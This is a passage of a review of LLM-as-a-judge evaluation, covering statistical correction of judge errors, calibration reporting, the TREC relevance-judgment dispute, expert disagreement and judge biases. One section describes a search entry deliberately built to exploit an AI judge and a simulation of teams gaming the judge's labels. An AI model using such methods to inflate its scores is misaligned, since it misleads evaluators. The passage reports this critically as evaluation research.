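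The judge has settled 800 questions, but on the 200 where it disagrees with the model, either is equally likely to be right. The variance per question was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 before judging and is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 afterwards. A random sample of human labels can therefore shrink to 56% of its original size with the same precision. As both models approach perfect accuracy, this figure approaches 50% but never drops below it. A weaker judge would be wrong in most of the disagreements and would reduce the sample less. So would a judge that shared some of the model's mistakes, because it would accept those answers.

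This arithmetic assumes that people label a random sample. Evaluators could in principle save more labels by sampling the answers the judge rejected more heavily, with known probabilities, but they would first need evidence that nearly all the accepted answers are correct. They could also avoid the limit by giving the judge a reference answer or a program to run, so that it becomes more accurate than the model. If an expert writes the reference answer, that is human work too, but evaluators can reuse it for every model that answers the same question.

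### One calibration for two models

A team that has already labeled answers from its current model may want to compare that model with a new one. Reusing the old calibration would let the team avoid labeling the new model's answers, but this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. The benchmark's answer key again stood in for human labels. On biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, low enough that the true value could be zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's.

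The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that Qwen appears to lead.

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
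| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was ahead, but the uncorrected judge scored Qwen well ahead. The shared correction made this error much worse. With one calibration for both models, the formula divides the reported gap by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. This division is meant to undo a judge's shrinking of a real gap. Here the gap came from the judge's uneven treatment of the two models, so dividing by J enlarged the bias. The interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

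Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ used no more labels in total than the shared calibration and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

The setup probably made the judge look worse than it would in normal use. The judge assessed reasoning, but the answer key recorded only the final choice, so when the judge rejected a correct choice because of faulty reasoning, that counted as a judge error. Even so, a calibration shared across models fails whenever the judge's error rates differ between them, whatever the cause.

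A difference in J between two models is a warning sign, but a small difference doesn't prove that they can safely share a correction. In math, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of almost 9 points when the two models were practically tied. A correct comparison also doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. In law, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true scores were 33% and 31%. The reported gap was almost exactly right because the judge overstated both scores by about 39 points.

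A judge's error rates can also vary among one model's answers. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long answers, then correcting each group's results before combining them. This leaves fewer labels for each group. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) similarly calibrates a judge's stated confidence within groups, such as answers from the judge's own model family.

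### When the judge model changes

A correction applies only to the judge it was estimated for, and developers replace their models often. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight judges from two model families grade the same outputs, so any change in the results had to come from the judging. Newer and larger judges were not consistently better. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, but on another dataset the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest. None of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models showed a reliable improvement.

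Judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that judges were right 96.5% of the time on average when classifying answers as accurate or inaccurate. But switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and using a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points. Either change can therefore invalidate a correction estimated before it.

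Switching to a better judge can make the result worse if the correction is not updated. Suppose the new judge has the same 90% sensitivity as the example judge, but 90% specificity instead of 70%. It accepts 34% of the answers from the model that is right 30% of the time. The old correction turns this into (0.34 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 7%, which is much further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 34%.

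The remedy costs little if the team has kept its calibration outputs and their human labels. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, the team can measure the new judge's error rates on those outputs without paying for new labels. With PPI++, the labeled outputs must still come from the model under test. The team should also record the judge's exact model version and provider so it can tell when the judge has changed. The International Network recommends recording these details and keeping full logs of the judge's verdicts.

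### What a calibration report contains

Another team should be able to repeat the correction from the published details, or see why it doesn't apply to their own case. Combining the checklists in the research with the official guidance gives these contents:

- The quantity the evaluators want to estimate, whether the published figure is corrected, and by which method.
- The judge's model version, provider, prompt and settings, and what the software did with verdicts it could not read.
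- Who labeled the outputs, including their number and qualifications, how many people saw each output and how they settled disagreements.
- Which outputs they labeled, including which models produced them, how the evaluators selected them and how many were correct and incorrect.
- The judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each judged model, with intervals, and the difference in J for any two models under comparison.
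- The interval around the final figure and the sources of randomness it covers.
- A statement that the evaluators did not use these labels to choose or tune the judge.

Unreadable verdicts can distort a result. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, judges debated before deciding, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But the software had counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and had not recorded how often this happened, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from the debate.

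It matters who the labelers are, because correcting a judge with their labels brings it closer to their judgments. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses studies in which the raters or outputs differ from those the system will meet in use. Its method combines the available human ratings with ratings from an AI judge told to answer as people of particular backgrounds would. The estimates are valid if the method either predicts human ratings well from the AI ones or accurately reweights the sample to match the intended population. Both require a record of who the raters were.

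Evaluators also have to report when a correction has failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises them to weaken their claim if J is low or differs clearly between the models. Trying several corrections and publishing the most favorable one would defeat the purpose of measuring the judge's errors.

Tuning a judge on the same labels used to calibrate it can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 judge prompts on 100 labeled outputs and keeps the one that agrees best with the labels. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 87% by luck. A correction based on that figure will be too small. The International Network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and other parts of their procedure on data kept separate from the set used for final results. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to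 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until tuning is finished. A team with 200 human labels would then have only 40 to 60 for measuring the judge's errors.

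## The case for leaving the verdict to people

Correction uses human labels to measure an AI judge's errors, but the judge still gives most of the verdicts. Some evaluators think people should give them all, at least when the result will serve as a standard or settle an important decision. They argue that a model shouldn't define the standard for measuring other models, that it can't reliably grade work it couldn't do itself, and that somebody has to be accountable for the verdict. These arguments are independent and don't all require the same amount of human work.

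### When a model writes the answer key

The circularity argument comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. Researchers test their systems each year at the NIST-sponsored Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Every system searches the same documents for the same topics. The organizers pool the systems' highest-ranked documents, and a person reads the pool and marks the relevant ones. These relevance judgments become the answer key. A typical set takes about six contractors two to four weeks to produce, so it is very tempting to use a language model instead.

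In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024), a researcher at NIST, starts from the idea that searching and judging are the same task. A search engine predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a model that grades the engine's results. If the model were the better predictor, developers would use it as the search engine. Grading a search engine against the model's judgments therefore measures how closely the two systems agree.

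Using an AI judge's labels as the answer key also limits how well a better system can score. Suppose ten documents are relevant to a topic, and the judge's key contains eight of them plus two irrelevant ones. A perfect system that returns the ten relevant documents scores 80%, while a system that copies the judge scores 100% despite returning two irrelevant documents. A system loses points wherever it correctly disagrees with the judge, so a new, better model can score lower than the old one that produced the key.

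Soboroff concedes that a human key has the same ceiling. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor graded against the first would also score below 100%. Preferring the human key therefore requires another reason. Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that search engines exist to serve people, so only people can determine whether a document is useful. The main concern in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which they wrote with others, is that "LLMs are not people." This reason is strong when the question is what helps a reader, but weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a calculation is right.

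Later evidence supports the claim that searching and judging are one task. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers, models that reorder a search engine's results, as judges without further training. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA, a dedicated AI judge built on GPT-4o, in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. They also tended to rate their own search results highest.

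### The dispute over TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), including Soboroff, came to the opposite conclusion in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They compared human and AI judgments of 77 entries that 19 teams submitted to TREC 2024. UMBRELA judged all 301 topics, while NIST's assessors judged 27 of them entirely by hand.

On those 27 topics, the two sets of judgments ranked the entries in nearly the same order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about 5% of pairs. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but leniency that helps every entry equally doesn't change the ranking. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that its judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for comparing systems. The study also tested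 discarding the passages UMBRELA labeled irrelevant before assessors judged the rest, either with or without seeing its labels. Neither version had an obvious benefit.

They also found cases where the assessor seemed to be wrong. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. UMBRELA rejected a document about people of Eastern European heritage, but the assessor gave it top marks.

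Clarke and Dietz replied that much of the agreement came from easy comparisons, a problem MT-Bench also had. Among the 20 best entries, which a new system has to beat, tau fell to 0.51, meaning the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of these entries.

Clarke's team designed one entry to exploit an AI judge. The team pooled documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them and put those it rated highest first. The entry ranked 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under the assessors'.

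Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the judge this way. They used UMBRELA's labels both to reorder each entry's results and to grade them. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 under these labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels. Among the top 60 entries, tau fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, but that figure means little because five entries make only ten pairs. The reordering also made the entries more alike, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but noise can't explain such inflated scores. Honest teams would also have a reason to reorder their results, because it consistently improved their scores under the human labels.

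Neither side could say how much two people would have disagreed about the top 20 entries, because Upadhyay's group had no budget for a second assessor. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees in which using different people's judgments did not change the order of the systems. If that were also true of the best entries of 2024, the disagreement with UMBRELA would be strong evidence against UMBRELA.

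*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* offers another defense of AI judges. It suggests that circularity may not matter if the judge costs too much to run as a search engine, or if it has information that the judged systems lack. The cost argument is weak because developers can afford to have an expensive judge reorder just the top few documents. Soboroff accepts the information argument because a judge trained on human judgments for the same topics has information the systems don't.

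*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach with systems that help readers assess the trustworthiness of news. Its judge received human-made rubrics and labeled examples, so people still set the standard, although they don't give each verdict. The judge's ranking correlated with the human one, with a tau of 0.678 on one task and 0.872 on another.

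TREC's human assessors again judged relevance in 2025, while automated judging became a task for participants, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

The circularity argument is a good reason not to make an AI judge the only standard, especially when developers can build the judge into their systems or train against it. It is a weaker objection to a judge whose verdicts people check separately for each system. Human labels on 27 topics were enough to expose the entry designed to exploit the judge.

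### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Suppose a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end. Under a simplified accounting rule for low-value leases, it spreads the $21,000 evenly over 24 months, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that doesn't apply the rule could accept an answer of $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

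*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three people then marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models also served as judges.

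The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels (kappa) when grading one answer at a time, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
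| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did little better than chance on the questions it had failed. A human-written reference raised agreement sharply on the same questions, so even if they were harder to grade, that can't be the whole explanation. Letting the judge write its own reference didn't help in the same way. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had failed.

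The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Evaluators can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing their own, but they do have to check it. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong results or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions.

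These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of the questions. But evaluators usually want to test the newest models on questions that are still hard, where a judge of similar ability is also likely to fail. Dorner and colleagues' limit on how much human labeling such a judge can save is another reason not to rely on it alone. The study of the 2024 judges supports having people write or verify the answer key, but it doesn't show that they need to grade every answer.

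### Work that has no answer key

Nobody can write a reference answer for some tasks, such as judging which of two research proposals is better before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

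The final test contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals. Each label comes from one researcher who felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, while the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels.

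Part of the models' failure came from judging proposals by how well they answered the safety research questions they responded to. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on this, but the models often did anyway. When Baig's group removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, agreeing with 69% of the labels. A better prompt might therefore close some of the gap.

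Models can also be too lenient when judging proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B recognized all the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Evaluators would need the experts' labels to detect either kind of error.

### When the experts disagree

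TASTE's human labels are less reliable than the 77% suggests. When the researchers first scored the proposals, any two of them agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussion. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it further, so the 77% describes the clearest cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's verdict is almost no help in predicting another's.

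Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Two careful experts can disagree for these reasons without either having made a mistake.

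In those cases a human label records one expert's opinion, and a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. The test also can't show whether the experts chose the proposals that would have led to better research. Because a single expert's grade can be as arbitrary as a model's, anyone who leaves such verdicts to people has to decide which people, how many, and what to do when they disagree.

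### Who answers for the verdict

The argument from responsibility would hold even if AI judges were as accurate as experts. When a wrong verdict leads a company to release a harmful model, somebody has to explain the decision, correct it and accept the consequences. An AI judge can produce reasons, but it can't bear consequences such as losing a job or a license. Measuring its errors doesn't solve this problem, because the people harmed can learn from a specificity of 95% how often the judge accepts a bad output, but not who decided that this rate was acceptable.

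In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization, and 17 other groups asked NIST for documented human oversight when evaluators test systems for use in housing, lending, criminal justice and other high-stakes areas. They also asked that these evaluations include human review, adversarial testing and field tests as well as automated benchmarks. They did not ask that a named person answer for each verdict.

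The request drew on NFHA's experience using automated scoring to test whether language models steer homebuyers toward or away from areas because of race. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found invented information and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a provider can withdraw the judge model, which breaks the evaluation. After that, nobody can rerun the judge to examine a disputed verdict.

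A person can be responsible for an evaluation without grading every output. The head of a medical laboratory answers for thousands of test results without performing each test, and an evaluator could similarly answer for the decision to rely on a judge. But a person's approval means little if they haven't checked anything. Soboroff cites research showing that people tend to trust computers more than they should, so a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may simply approve it. The case for leaving the verdict to people is strongest for high-materiality decisions, where a person needs enough time and evidence to reach an independent conclusion.

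### What hand grading leaves out

Human grading is slow, so evaluations that rely on it tend to be small. TASTE took the researchers about 90 hours of scoring and discussion, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, and the estimate for human researchers is also uncertain by about 9 points. The 17-point gap between them could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

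The test is even less able to rank the models. Two models would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Chance also inflates the top score. Even if all 19 models' preferences were unrelated to the experts', we would still expect the best model to score close to 60%. Fable 5's result may be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% is not evidence that a model's preferences are the reverse of the experts'. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 1,000 pairs and, at the same pace, about 1,000 hours of researchers' time.

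Small samples also miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its replies. If experts grade 50 replies and never make a mistake, there is a 61% chance that they see no dangerous advice. Finding none would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. An AI judge could read 10,000 replies, about 100 of which would be dangerous. Even if it missed half of them, it would flag about 50 for people to examine, along with any safe replies it flagged by mistake.

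## What agreement with human labels shows

The three positions differ first on how much an AI judge's agreement with people proves. The largest recent test of that agreement is the audit by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026.

The audit used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench labeled for objective correctness in subjects such as math and coding, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and its raw agreement was 0.849. Every judge's kappa was 0.34 to 0.41 below its raw agreement. Norman's group concluded that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell better answers from worse ones.

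### Ties explain about half of the gap

The audit attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement is too low to explain it if the three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) are equally common. Chance agreement would then be one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of about 0.69, which is possible only if one label is far more common than the others.

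A better explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Raw agreement in the audit excludes comparisons that people called ties. The audit doesn't specify whether kappa also excludes them, but a second study suggests that it includes them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same models on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties throughout. The best setup agreed with people 71.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.36. Combining that value with the audit's kappas gives the raw agreement the audit should have found with ties included.

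| Judge | Audit: agreement without ties | Audit: kappa | Agreement with ties, implied by kappa | Agreement with ties, measured by Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 64% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 65% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.447 | 64% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 64% | 58.0% |

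Four of the five match to within two points. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, whose agreement in Soumik's tests depended heavily on the prompt.

By the same calculation, counting ties lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement from 85% to about 69%, and correcting for chance then gives the kappa of 0.51. Each step accounts for about half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If a third of the human labels are ties, Gemini would have matched only about a third of those, making it poor at recognizing when people saw no difference. RewardBench has two labels, in random order, and chance correction alone explains the gap there. GPT-5.4's raw agreement of 94.0% should give a kappa of 0.88, and the audit reports 0.879.

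The kappas are still informative, as is the warning against reading 85% as near-perfect agreement. But a kappa near 0.5 doesn't show that the judges are worse than people. In the original MT-Bench study, agreement between two people was 63% and 67% with ties included, which corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.42 and 0.49. The 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511. A supporter of replacement can fairly say that the best judges match a person about as well as another person does, though a skeptic can answer that one person's preference is a weak standard on these questions.

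### The best judge depends on the benchmark

If people agree with each other only moderately, even a much better judge can't score much higher against their labels. For example, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench, where it was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

Rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

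Some of this movement is noise. With 2,391 comparisons, each MT-Bench kappa has a 95% interval of about ±0.03, and only 0.035 separates 5th place from 17th. On JudgeBench, MiniMax had a kappa of 0.715 and Llama only 0.283, a difference too large to dismiss as noise. A team that picked Llama for its MT-Bench result would have had one of the audit's worst judges of whether an answer is correct.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

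Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times at a temperature of zero. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but it was also the most affected by the order of the answers, with a position bias of 0.192. On JudgeBench, its kappa was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

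The audit shows the judge each pair in both orders and defines position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. Taken literally, Qwen's 0.192 means that the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. Without ties, at least 38% of its verdicts would have to change when the answers switch places, but the audit reports a change in only 18.9%. Ties could explain some of the mismatch, because each one lowers the first answer's share of wins. The exact size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but order clearly affected Qwen, which changed 36.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the answers switched places.

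A judge can also have high average repeatability but be unstable on some items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini never reversed its verdict on two of ten questions but did so between 44% and 46% of the time on three others, where a single verdict provides almost no information. Rewording the instructions adds further variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that rewording almost always reduced agreement more than repeating the same prompt did. Agreement usually fell most when the judges assessed coherence.

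A judge must be stable, but it must also change its verdict when something important changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that neither property limits the other. A judge that accepts everything, like Judge X in the earlier example, is perfectly stable but useless, because its verdict never changes.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether AI judges change their verdict when they should. They took pairs of correct answers in which the clearer one was better, then replaced the clearer answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its conclusion. One rewritten solution divides a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale before reaching the right amount. After allowing for random changes, GPT-3.5 Turbo still preferred the nonsense in 35 of 100 cases, and five models from 2026 did so in 2 to 10.

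Norman's group recommends a minimum protocol of five steps before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show the judge every pair in both orders and report its position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at a temperature of zero, with stored responses switched off so that each run is new.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
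5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first step should also include calculating both figures on the same items and stating how ties count. The protocol leaves out formatting and tone, which affect current judges more than position does. It does not replace a calibration set from the team's own task.

### How large the known biases are

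Lukassen and colleagues measured biases by changing one feature of a comparison at a time and counting how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they gave the judge the original prompt again. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts for two models from 2024 and three from 2026.

| Change to the comparison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
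|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| Either answer given an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from these newer models. It persists in some others, and the audit found that it tends to grow on difficult items. Swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 9.9% of the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

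Measured position bias also depends on the test. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the audit reports 0.125. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, so they could easily avoid choosing by position. Order is more likely to matter when the answers differ and the judge is unsure which is better.

Cheaper judges may also bring back position bias. Lukassen's group tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Using the typical 2026 language model as a judge cost 37 times as much. All eight typed models showed position bias, changing 8 to 24 verdicts per 100, although their instructions told them to ignore the order.

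### Why studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. Soumik found a strong preference for longer answers in three of five models, and Lukassen's group found that newer models penalize padding. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

In the audit, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which is surprisingly small. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. Good answers are also often longer because they are more complete, so even an unbiased judge might show some correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that length bias has gone.

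Soumik separated length from quality by having a model lengthen 50 answers to nearly three times their size without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Three judges favored the padded answers, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with only 50 pairs neither score is clearly different from zero. When choosing between a complete answer and the same answer with more than half cut off, all five models picked the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize useful length.

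Lukassen's group padded answers with redundant sentences and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, while the five 2026 models penalized them. Padding only the worse answer doesn't reveal a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias would choose the better answer anyway. When the better answer was padded, each of the 2026 models changed 10 to 19 of 100 verdicts.

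*Auditing the Judge*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases in which people and models disagreed to find out what influences the models. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of tests. This may still be compatible with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o is neutral about length, because a reversal rate counts changes in both directions, whereas Soumik's score lets them cancel out. A judge that prefers the longer answer in half of the cases and the shorter one in the other half would score zero on Soumik's measure and still be very sensitive to length.

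An evaluator therefore can't assume a standard length bias and subtract it. It is safer to test how the chosen judge reacts on the actual task by padding the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others.

### Formatting and tone

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10.

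People might also find markdown easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but the gap is large for most of the judges. If one of two similar models uses more bullet points, such a judge could prefer it for that reason alone.

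*Auditing the Judge* found a related effect in GPT-4o, although the model showed almost no preference for or against markdown. EconoTimes reports that rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, compared with an average of 28.6% across the models tested. On average, a more professional tone reversed 15.4% of verdicts and technical jargon reversed 8.3%. Rewriting an answer as a list may change what it seems to cover as well as how it looks, which could explain why lists affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than markdown did.

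In Lukassen's tests, emotional tone affected the 2026 models more than any other feature in most cases. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed 29 to 38 of 100 verdicts. One rewritten answer, for example, calculates the price of two cars correctly but opens with a question about whether this really has to be spelled out. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, since an angry explanation can also be less clear. The newer judges also penalized answers for the invented citations, which may be reasonable too, but the study did not test real citations.

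### Remedies can help on one task and hurt on another

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and record a tie when its verdicts differ. In Soumik's study, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it lowered agreement for all five models because ties replaced some correct verdicts. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Lukassen's group instead averaged the probabilities from the two orders, which removes position bias without forcing ties. This took twice as many judge calls and changed the typed models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

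Soumik also combined the two orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On MT-Bench, agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. On LLMBar, the same method reduced Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone never lowered agreement for any of the five models on either benchmark, and it reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. That is still a strong preference, so Soumik advises evaluators to give all answers the same formatting before judging.

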